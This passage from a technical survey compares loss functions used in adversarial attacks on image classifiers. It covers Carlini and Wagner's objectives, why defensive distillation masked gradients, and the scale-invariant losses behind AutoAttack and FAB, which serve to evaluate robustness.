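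Apart from ties, $f_2$, $f_3$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ meet the condition that $f$ should be at most zero exactly when the label is $t$. But $f_4$ and the repaired $f_5$ reach zero only when $p_t$ is at least 0.5. With ten classes, the target can have the highest probability even when $p_t$ is well below 0.5.

### The experiment

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 random instances with every combination of the seven objectives and three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1:

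- **Projected gradient descent** clips the image after each step. This can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the clipping changes the image without their taking account of it.
- **Clipped gradient descent** lets the variables go out of range and clips them only when computing $f$. A variable that has gone far out of range then has a zero derivative, so the search may never bring it back.
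- **Change of variables** writes each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises $w_i$ without any limits.

For each instance, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 iterations of Adam at each value of $c$, for a total of 200,000 iterations per attack on one image. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. The next table gives the MNIST results for randomly chosen targets, which they call the average case. The first number is the mean $L_2$ distortion over successful attacks, and the percentage is the success rate.

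| Objective | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $f_5$ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| $f_6$ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

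With the change of variables, the probability margin $f_2$ succeeded on 44% of instances and the score margin $f_6$ on all of them. The objective labelled cross-entropy, $f_1$, also always succeeded, but with 25% larger distortion than $f_6$. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

The mean distortion of 3.22 for $f_2$ looks better than the 3.47 for $f_6$ only because it leaves out the 56% of instances on which $f_2$ failed, which were presumably the harder ones. The effect is stronger when the attacker has to reach the most difficult target for each image. In that case $f_2$ has a mean of 2.93 but succeeds only 18% of the time, while $f_6$ has a mean of 6.03 and always succeeds. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which is true only for distortion among the objectives that always succeeded.

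Carlini and Wagner chose $f_6$ for their attacks, so their code, *nn robust attacks*, asks the user for a model without its softmax. The attack's other details mattered less than the choice of objective. In a 2022 essay, Carlini called the attack too complicated. He wrote that components such as the tanh formula each improved it by about 5%, and that plain gradient descent would have given an entirely passable attack.

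### Why one constant does not suit the whole search

Carlini and Wagner's explanation starts from how the target class's score changes along a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows a logistic curve, which is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

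The search can move away from the original image only if the penalty falls faster than the distance grows, so the constant $c$ must exceed one divided by the length of the gradient of $f$. The average gradient was about one millionth ($2^{-20}$) near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end, where the penalty outweighs the distance and the search overshoots. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average constant for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

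The two-pixel classifier has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its scores are multiplied by 10, A's probability at (1, 0.6) becomes 0.999993. The score margin then falls by 60 per unit of $a$ everywhere, so minimising $2a^2 + c f$ with any $c$ above about 0.013 brings the search to the boundary. The probability margin falls by only 0.0008 per unit of $a$ at the start and by 30 at the boundary. With small steps, gradient descent on $f_2$ therefore stalls close to the original image unless $c$ is above about 33, which is more than a thousand times the 0.027 that would be enough near the boundary.

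The results for $f_4$ and $f_5$ give strong support to this explanation, provided Carlini and Wagner ran $f_5$ as $-\log(2p_t)$. The gradients are then

$$\nabla f_4 = -\nabla p_t \qquad\qquad \nabla f_5 = -\frac{1}{p_t} \nabla p_t$$

where the first formula holds until $p_t$ reaches 0.5. These gradients point in the same direction at every image and differ only in length. Dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the flat start of the logistic curve. With the change of variables, $f_4$ succeeded 55% of the time and $f_5$ 100% of the time. Adam doesn't remove the difference, because it rescales the combined gradient of the distance and the penalty and so cannot restore the balance between them.

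Carlini and Wagner apply this explanation to $f_1$ as well as $f_4$, and their text switches between the two names mid-argument, but the explanation doesn't fit $f_1$ if the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. That loss, $-\log p_t$, differs from $f_5$ only by a constant, so it has the same gradient and is steep at the start. If they had used it for $f_1$, the attack would have taken the same steps as with $f_5$ for the same $c$ and should have given nearly the same distortion, but the reported values are 4.35 for $f_1$ and 3.58 for $f_5$. The function $\log(1 - p_t) + 1$, which the draft suggests, fits much better. Its gradient, $-\nabla p_t/(1 - p_t)$, is tiny at the start, and the function falls without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1, so it rewards the attack for moving further than it needs to.

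Carlini and Wagner probably ran something like this under the name of cross-entropy, though the published formulas are not enough to confirm this. If they did, the result for the usual targeted cross-entropy is the one for $f_5$, whose distortion was only 3% larger than that of $f_6$. The experiment is good evidence against minimising a bare probability together with a distance, but weak evidence against cross-entropy in targeted attacks.

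### The confidence parameter

For their final attack, Carlini and Wagner moved the point at which the hinge stops:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, their default, the penalty stops falling as soon as the target has the highest score. With $\kappa = 20$, it falls until the target leads every other class by 20, which makes the target's probability about 500 million times that of the runner-up. In the two-pixel example with the original scores, setting $\kappa = 0.3$ makes the attack end at (0.75, 0.85) instead of (0.8, 0.8).

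A larger $\kappa$ requires more distortion, but it makes the adversarial example more likely to fool a second network that the attacker did not use to construct it. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose linearly with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. They needed $\kappa = 40$ to get the same result on a network trained with defensive distillation.

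These values apply only to networks with scores of a similar size. If the two-pixel classifier's scores were 100 times larger, $\kappa = 0.3$ would move the attack's endpoint by 0.0005 per pixel.

### Controlling for the length of the gradient

Later work separated the direction of the gradient from its length more directly. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed the targeted cross-entropy $L_t = -\log p_t$ with the formula

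$$\nabla_x L_t = \sum_{m \neq t} p_m \left(\nabla_x z_m - \nabla_x z_t\right)$$

The weights sum to $1 - p_t$, so the gradient starts at nearly full strength and shrinks as the target's probability rises, as in the two-pixel example. An attack that uses cross-entropy therefore cannot push an image far beyond the boundary, while one that uses a score margin can continue until the margin reaches whatever $\kappa$ the attacker chooses. Taking the sign of the gradient only delays the limit on cross-entropy.

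Ozbulak and colleagues then used each of four methods to generate 1,000 targeted adversarial examples against ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They ran the experiment twice, once multiplying every gradient by the same constant and once rescaling every step so that the absolute changes to all the pixel values had the same sum. The table shows the mean number of iterations before the label changed to the target.

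| Method | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target's score alone | 134 | 80 |
| Score margin | 126 | 95 |

With equal steps, cross-entropy was the fastest and needed the smallest total $L_2$ change, which indicates that its gradient points in a useful direction in targeted attacks. The experiment had no distance penalty and no $c$, so this result is consistent with the finding that $f_6$ is a good objective to combine with a distance.

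The sign method's poor result is harder to interpret because the rescaling gave it shorter steps than the other methods in both the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. For a given sum of absolute changes, a step that changes every value equally has the smallest possible $L_2$ length and $L_\infty$ size. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget would not scale steps this way.

Rony and colleagues removed $c$. When they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ between images, a factor of about 65,000. Their own attack uses cross-entropy, scales its gradient to a fixed length at every step, and places the altered image at a set $L_2$ distance from the original. If the image is already adversarial, the next distance is slightly smaller, and otherwise it is slightly larger. This attack found $L_2$ distortions comparable to Carlini and Wagner's in about a hundredth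 of the iterations. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet it did better than theirs, and took less than 10 minutes for 1,000 images instead of more than 35 hours. Untargeted attacks are a demanding test of cross-entropy, because its gradient starts out tiny when the classifier is confident. The result therefore shows that much of the trouble with cross-entropy lay in balancing its gradient against the distance.

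### Attacks that use only the sign

Projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ budget has no distance term to balance, and each step uses only the sign of the gradient.

With the formulas repaired, the seven objectives reduce to three for a sign-based attack until it succeeds. The usual cross-entropy, $f_4$ and $f_5$ all fall as $p_t$ rises, so their gradients have the same signs. The gradients of $f_2$ and $f_3$ also share signs because both objectives depend on the probability margin, and those of $f_6$ and $f_7$ do because both depend on the score margin. The gap between 55% and 100% for $f_4$ and $f_5$ should therefore disappear in a sign-based attack, apart from the effects of rounding and of where $f_4$ stops.

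The gradients still differ in direction. Suppose the correct class has a probability close to 1, the runner-up has 0.001 and the target has 0.000001. A step that reduces $p_y - p_t$ gives the runner-up's score a weight of about 0.001 and the target's score a weight of about 0.000002, because raising the runner-up's score lowers $p_y$ much more than raising the target's score does. The probability margin therefore pushes a targeted attack towards the runner-up instead of the target, and taking the sign doesn't correct this. The score margin gives the target's score and the correct class's score weights of equal size.

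In an untargeted attack, the runner-up is a perfectly good destination. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, maximise $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability of a wrong class. This is the untargeted form of $f_2$ without its hinge, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x (p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y \nabla_x (-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

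The first term is an untargeted cross-entropy gradient, and the second is a targeted one aimed at the highest-scoring wrong class. While the classifier is confident and correct, the first term has almost all the weight in the formula, although the gradient itself is small. The second term gains weight as the attack approaches the decision boundary.

Xie and colleagues tested this objective with sign steps on 29 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. They report that it consistently outperformed existing individual attacks, including ones based on cross-entropy and on the score margin. So an objective that failed on more than half the instances in 2016 became a leading one after the attack no longer used the distance term, the target or the gradient's length. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin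 Attack* (2022) had chosen the score margin for the same kind of attack, so the ranking of objectives isn't fixed even for these attacks.

A classifier's confidence also limits where the 2024 result applies. When the two-pixel classifier's scores are multiplied by 100, rounding reduces the gradient of the probability margin to zero, as it does for the untargeted cross-entropy.

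## Defensive distillation: a defence that flattened the softmax

Defensive distillation is a method of training a neural network to resist adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut the success rate of one attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with a 100% success rate. Most of the earlier attacks had failed because the training made the scores much larger, as the factor of 100 did in the two-pixel example, and the gradients rounded to zero.

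### Training at one temperature, deploying at another

In ordinary distillation, a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size and trained them at a high temperature $T$, dividing the scores by $T$ before the softmax. The defence has four steps.

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as $T = 100$.
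2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Deploy the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to discourage overconfident predictions. They also noted that the derivative of the softmax contains a factor of $1/T$, so for fixed scores a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They believed the weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said the idea needed more formal analysis.

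To test the defence, they took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network assign every image each of the nine wrong labels. The attack could alter at most 112 input values per image. The table shows how often it produced the intended label.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
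| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most about 1.4 percentage points. It also seemed to work against the fast gradient sign method. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reports that the attack's success rate on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$ fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at a distillation temperature of $T = 100$.

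Papernot and colleagues also estimated how much of an image an attacker had to alter. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to about 14%. But they used the same attack to find the smallest change, so the estimate would rise if the attack got worse at finding adversarial examples, even if the decision boundary didn't move.

### Why the gradients vanished

During training, the softmax receives $z/T$ instead of $z$. The network can fit the labels only if $z/T is about as large as the scores of an ordinary network, so it learns scores roughly $T$ times larger. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the scores large. The argument from the factor $1/T$ fails because it depends on the scores staying fixed.

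Carlini and Wagner measured the growth by adding up the absolute values of an image's ten scores. The total averaged 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482, or 83 times more, for one distilled at $T = 100$. Scores that average 48 in absolute value can differ by more than 100, and a gap slightly above 100 is enough to round the smaller probability to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner found that in most cases every probability except the largest did round to zero, and so did the gradient. The softmax had become almost an argmax, with an output of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, and this output, like the label, stayed constant when the image changed slightly.

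The original experiments had already recorded this effect. Papernot and colleagues ran their networks in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest number stored at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. The average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 of them with distillation at $T = 100$. They took this increase as evidence that the network had become smoother.

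Their confidence measurements point to saturation instead. They averaged the network's highest probability over all CIFAR-10 test images, counting misclassified images as zero. At $T = 20$ this average was 81.06% and the network's accuracy was 81.39%, so the average probability for correctly classified images was about 99.6%.

The soft labels seem to have contributed little. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher, and deployed it at temperature 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attacks were about the same as with the full procedure.

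### Two versions of the saliency-map attack

The attack in the table above is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced. It changes a few pixels by a large amount. In each round it considers every pair of pixels and calculates two numbers:

- $\alpha$ is the rate at which the target class's output rises as both pixels get brighter.
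- $\beta$ is the rate at which the outputs of all the other classes rise, added together.

Among pixel pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, the attack chooses the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ and sets both pixels to their extreme value.

The outputs can be either scores or probabilities. The original attack used scores, but its inventors told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to probabilities to attack distilled networks. This version fails because of rounding. The gradient of the target's probability is

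$$\nabla_x p_t = p_t \Big( \nabla_x z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j \Big)$$

and on a distilled network the factor $p_t$ is usually zero to machine precision.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the scores by $T$ before the softmax. They also chose one pixel at a time and replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$. At $T = 100$, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

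The version of the attack that uses scores bypasses the softmax, so rounding in the softmax can't stop it. Carlini and Wagner reported that this version also failed, and blamed the way it weights the classes. If a class's score rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays close to zero, but the attack gives this rise the same weight as a rise of 10 for a class that is close to winning.

The two-pixel classifier has the same problem. Suppose the attacker targets class B and considers one pixel at a time. Brightening the second pixel raises B's score at a rate of 3 and C's at a rate of 1, and leaves A's unchanged, so $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$. The attack therefore rejects the pixel, even though brightening it enough changes the label directly to B, and C can't become the label. When computed from probabilities, $\alpha$ is 0.44 and $\beta$ is −0.44, so the attack accepts the pixel. *Probabilistic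 Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) later addressed this flaw by giving less weight to the score gradients of classes with small probabilities.

Carlini and Wagner added that distillation magnifies the flaw because it makes the scores $T$ times larger. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every score by $T$ also multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by $T$, which changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pixel pairs. The attack would choose the same pixels. A distilled network is newly trained, so its scores may differ from the original's in other ways, but Carlini and Wagner didn't identify a difference that would make the attack fail.

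Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, found that the attack on scores works. They tested five variants of the attack with each kind of output on networks distilled at $T = 100$:

| Attack uses | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6–2.8% | 4.5–5.0% |
| Scores | 98.7–100% | 95.6–100% | 100% |

When Wiyatno and Xu's targeted attack on scores brightened pixels in MNIST images, it changed an average of 37 pixels on the network distilled at $T = 100$ and 52 on one distilled at $T = 1$. So the high temperature didn't make this attack harder. Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target for each image and set no limit on the number of rounds, which helps an attack. But Carlini and Wagner had reported that all previous attacks failed, even when aiming for the easiest target. Wiyatno and Xu noted the contradiction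 without explaining it.

### The dispute over targeted gradient attacks

Carlini and Wagner also reported that two attacks with the targeted cross-entropy $L_t = -\log p_t$ failed on distilled networks because the gradient was zero. The attacks were the search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 and a targeted form of the fast gradient sign method. But in exact arithmetic this gradient doesn't vanish, because the targeted loss is steep when the classifier is confident in the correct class.

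On a computer, as in the two-pixel example, the gradient avoids rounding to zero only if the program computes the loss directly from the scores, without first computing the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to the rounding of the softmax output and its gradient. This suggests that their program computed the probabilities first, though they did not give the formula it used for these attacks. They found that the 2013 search worked again when they replaced cross-entropy with their score-based objective, and said that dividing the scores by $T$ would also make it work.

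Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the fast gradient sign method to attack networks distilled at $T = 50$, with images of digits, house numbers and letters. On the digits and letters, the gradients for the untargeted attack underflowed, and the attack usually returned the original images unchanged. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks were as vulnerable as the other networks. They suggested that the reason was the factor $1/p_t$ in the gradient of $\log p_t$, the same factor that separates $f_5$ from $f_4$. This factor cancels the tiny factor in $\nabla_x p_t$, but only if the program doesn't first round $p_t$ to zero. Their program must therefore have kept enough precision for most images.

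Katzir and Elovici followed up this result with a network that distinguished only two MNIST digits, distilled at $T = 30$. The untargeted fast gradient sign method and its iterative form mostly failed, while the targeted versions of both succeeded. This surprised them, because with only two classes, an image that leaves one class has to enter the other. If $y$ is the correct class and $t$ the other, the directions in which the two attacks move are

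$$\begin{aligned} \text{untargeted:} \quad \nabla_x L_y &= p_t\, \nabla_x (z_t - z_y) \\ \text{targeted:} \quad -\nabla_x L_t &= p_y\, \nabla_x (z_t - z_y) \end{aligned}$$

The two directions are identical and only the factors in front differ, so in exact arithmetic a sign step would produce the same image in both cases. On the distilled network, $p_t$ rounds to 0 and $p_y$ rounds to 1. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of limited precision better than a ten-class experiment, where the directions can also differ.

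Distillation protects only against untargeted attacks that lose their gradient in the softmax. Katzir and Elovici concluded from a similar calculation for any number of classes that it can give complete protection against untargeted attacks, but that claim is too strong. An attacker who wants any wrong label can choose a target, and the untargeted score attacks in Wiyatno and Xu's experiment succeeded on every MNIST image at $T = 100$.

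Katzir and Elovici also argued that any defence that blocks targeted attacks must stop the network from learning, because these attacks use the same gradient as training. Their proof covers the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's score, which approaches −1, but not how strongly that score responds to the pixels. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because adversarial training can reduce that response while the network still learns to classify images.

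They treated the saliency-map attack as an exception because it failed despite being targeted. They explained that half of it is really untargeted, since it looks for a pixel that lowers the correct class's probability. A simpler explanation, which covers both halves, is that the attack differentiates $p_t$ rather than $\log p_t$, so nothing cancels the tiny factor.

Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign method after they divided the scores by $T$, and that they couldn't explain why. The result is puzzling because dividing by $T$ should bring the gradients back to an ordinary size. Carlini and Wagner gave no success rate for this test, and the 2016 report they cited, by Papernot and McDaniel, doesn't describe an attack that divides the scores.

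Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement with Ross and Doshi-Velez. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it produced the chosen target label, while Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy, so any wrong label counted. A single targeted step is also a weak attack. On Carlini and Wagner's undistilled MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time, even with the best $\epsilon$ for each image. But neither point explains why the attack would fail completely on a distilled network, and in the two-class experiment the two ways of counting are the same.

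### The distance to the boundary

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks used the score margin $f_6$, which doesn't involve the softmax. Against networks distilled at $T = 100$, these attacks reached their target on every image. The next table compares their average distortion for random targets on distilled and undistilled networks.

| Measure of change | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
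|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the distortion rose by between 12% and 25%. But on CIFAR-10 the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distortions both rose by about 80%, which is more than their descriptions, "slightly worse" and "approximately equal", suggest. The distilled network may have been somewhat more robust, or the attack may have made larger changes than it needed to. Either way, the $L_\infty$ distortion was still only 0.023, or about six brightness steps out of 255.

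They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of the saliency-map attack fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in the original experiment. But the correlation between temperature and the average $L_2$ distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, practically zero. They reported no similar test for CIFAR-10, so it's unclear whether temperature caused the increase there.

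Adversarial examples made on other networks provide separate evidence, because making them doesn't require the distilled network's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who trains an undistilled substitute and applies the fast gradient sign method to it. The resulting images fooled networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, although the same method failed when applied directly to those networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez likewise found that distilled networks resisted adversarial examples made on other networks no better than undefended ones did, and often worse. An attacker who sees only labels doesn't use the missing gradient either.

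These results show that the decision boundary was still close to the images after the gradient had disappeared. Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, accepted this in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that the method destroys the gradients that some attacks need instead of reducing the model's error. They called this gradient masking and proposed a revised method. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the revised method changes the training loss and keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The tutorial also cites a test on text-processing networks in which the original defence made little or no difference to robustness.

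*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the same criticism of all defences that rely on gradient masking: they exploit weaknesses in particular attacks and leave the adversarial examples in place. Some methods of measuring robustness avoid the masking that distillation causes. CLEVER, for example, estimates a network's robustness from gradients at many randomly altered copies of an image. It always takes those gradients from the scores, as *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) explains, so a saturated output layer doesn't affect it.

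## Rescaled scores and the AutoAttack loss

Defensive distillation enlarged a network's scores through training. In 2020 Croce and Hein showed that dividing the scores can undo this kind of masking. They divided one trained classifier's scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same attack each time. The labels stayed the same, but the measured robust accuracy depended heavily on the divisor.

### One classifier at four scales

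Atzmon and colleagues trained the classifier, a CIFAR-10 network, in 2019 with a defence that controls the network's level sets. Croce and Hein attacked it on 1,000 test images with 100 steps of projected gradient descent on cross-entropy, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. At the scores' original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

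The network labels 81.30% of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. With cross-entropy as the objective, robust accuracy on the same images stayed at 78.94% for every step size they tried, with or without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). With the score margin as the objective, it fell to about 40%. A test that used only cross-entropy would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by a factor of almost two. Atzmon and colleagues had avoided this mistake and reported 43.17%.

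In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two largest scores for the same network. The gaps ran to about 25,000, and most exceeded 103, the point at which the runner-up's probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. If an image has a gap of 10,000, dividing its scores by 10 leaves a gap of 1,000, so its gradient stays at zero. Dividing by 100 leaves a gap of 100, where the runner-up's probability is barely representable and the correct class's probability still rounds to 1. Only dividing by 1,000, which leaves a gap of 10, should fully restore the gradient.

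### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

An attacker could search for a good divisor for every network, but Croce and Hein preferred an objective that doesn't need one. Let $z_{\pi_1} \geq z_{\pi_2} \geq z_{\pi_3} \geq \dots$ be the scores in descending order. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{m(x)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin, the correct class's score minus the largest other score. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Replacing every score $z_i$ with $a z_i + c$, where $a > 0$, leaves the loss unchanged, because $c$ cancels in both differences and $a$ cancels in the ratio. For the two-pixel classifier at (1, 0.6), with scores (3, 1.8, 1.6), the loss is −1.2/1.4, or about −0.86. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −120/140, which is the same value.

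The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly labelled image and is positive only for a misclassified one. At (0.75, 0.85), where the label has changed to B, the loss is 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32.

The cancellation works even if $a$ and $c$ vary from image to image. The margin doesn't have this property, because the gradient of $a(x)\,m(x)$ contains an extra term, $m(x)\nabla a(x)$. A defender could exploit that by dividing all the scores by the gap between the top two. The margin would then equal 1 at every correctly labelled image, so its gradient would be zero, while DLR and its gradient would stay the same.

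Croce and Hein wrote that DLR has the same degrees of freedom as the classifier's decision, which is slightly too strong. Applying the same increasing function to every score preserves the label but can change DLR. Cubing the scores in the example gives (27, 5.832, 4.096) and changes DLR from −0.86 to −0.92. Any useful objective must change under some increasing functions, because one that stayed the same under all of them could depend only on the ranking of the classes, which, like the label, is constant almost everywhere.

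With two classes, a loss that is invariant to shifting and rescaling the scores can depend only on the label, because the sign of the difference between the two scores is all that remains. DLR therefore needs a third class to provide a second gap between scores. If its denominator used the second-highest score instead of the third-highest, the loss would be −1 for every correct label and 1 for every wrong one.

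The targeted version has a different denominator for a similar reason:

$$\text{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

If the target $t$ were the third-ranked class and the denominator were still $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$, the numerator and denominator would be equal while the image was correctly classified, so the loss would be constant at −1. Averaging the third and fourth scores in the denominator prevents this but requires at least four classes.

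### Auto-PGD and the 43 networks

Croce and Hein also blamed the fixed step size for misleading results. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and reduces them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best value hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

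To compare objectives, they attacked 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, using 100 steps and five random starts per attack. The table shows mean robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows the most successful of six ordinary versions, which used momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$.

| Objective | Fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
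| Score margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Under Auto-PGD, cross-entropy and the margin gave results within 2 points of each other on 33 of the 43 networks. Four networks account for about four-fifths of the average difference. The difference was largest for a network that Pang and colleagues trained in 2020 with a replacement for the usual softmax cross-entropy loss. Its robust accuracy was 85.58% under cross-entropy and less than 1% under either of the other objectives.

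DLR's lead over the margin is just as concentrated. With the best attack for each objective, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. DLR's average lead comes entirely from three networks, and on the rest the margin was slightly stronger on average. Croce and Hein concluded only that DLR is comparable to the margin, with less severe failures.

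Those failures can't come from a constant factor in the scores, which doesn't affect a sign step on the margin. The difference must lie in direction. For a correctly labelled image, the gradient of DLR is

$$\nabla_x \text{DLR} = \frac{\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - r\, \nabla_x z_{\pi_3} - (1 - r)\, \nabla_x z_y}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}, \qquad r = \frac{z_y - z_{\pi_2}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The margin gives equal weight to raising the runner-up's score and lowering the correct class's. DLR also gives weight to raising the runner-up's score, but splits the remaining weight between lowering the third class's score and lowering the correct class's. In a confident prediction with top scores of 10, 2 and 1, $r$ is 8/9, so DLR puts eight times as much weight on lowering the third class's score as on lowering the correct class's. In the two-pixel example, an $L_2$ attacker who follows the DLR gradient in a straight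 line reaches the boundary at (0.85, 0.85), after travelling 0.292 instead of 0.283.

This indirect route may explain why DLR does poorly in short attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, ran 20-step attacks on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. DLR was weaker than the margin on all seven and weaker than cross-entropy on two.

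### Two other ways to remove the scale

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of maximising a loss. At each step it replaces the scores with their linear approximations and estimates the distance from the current image to the boundary with every wrong class $l$:

$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y\|_q}$$

Here $q = 2$ for distances in the $L_2$ norm and $q = 1$ for $L_\infty$. A constant factor cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. In the two-pixel example, the $L_\infty$ distances at any scale are 1.2/6 = 0.2 for class B and 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 for class C, so the attack moves toward B.

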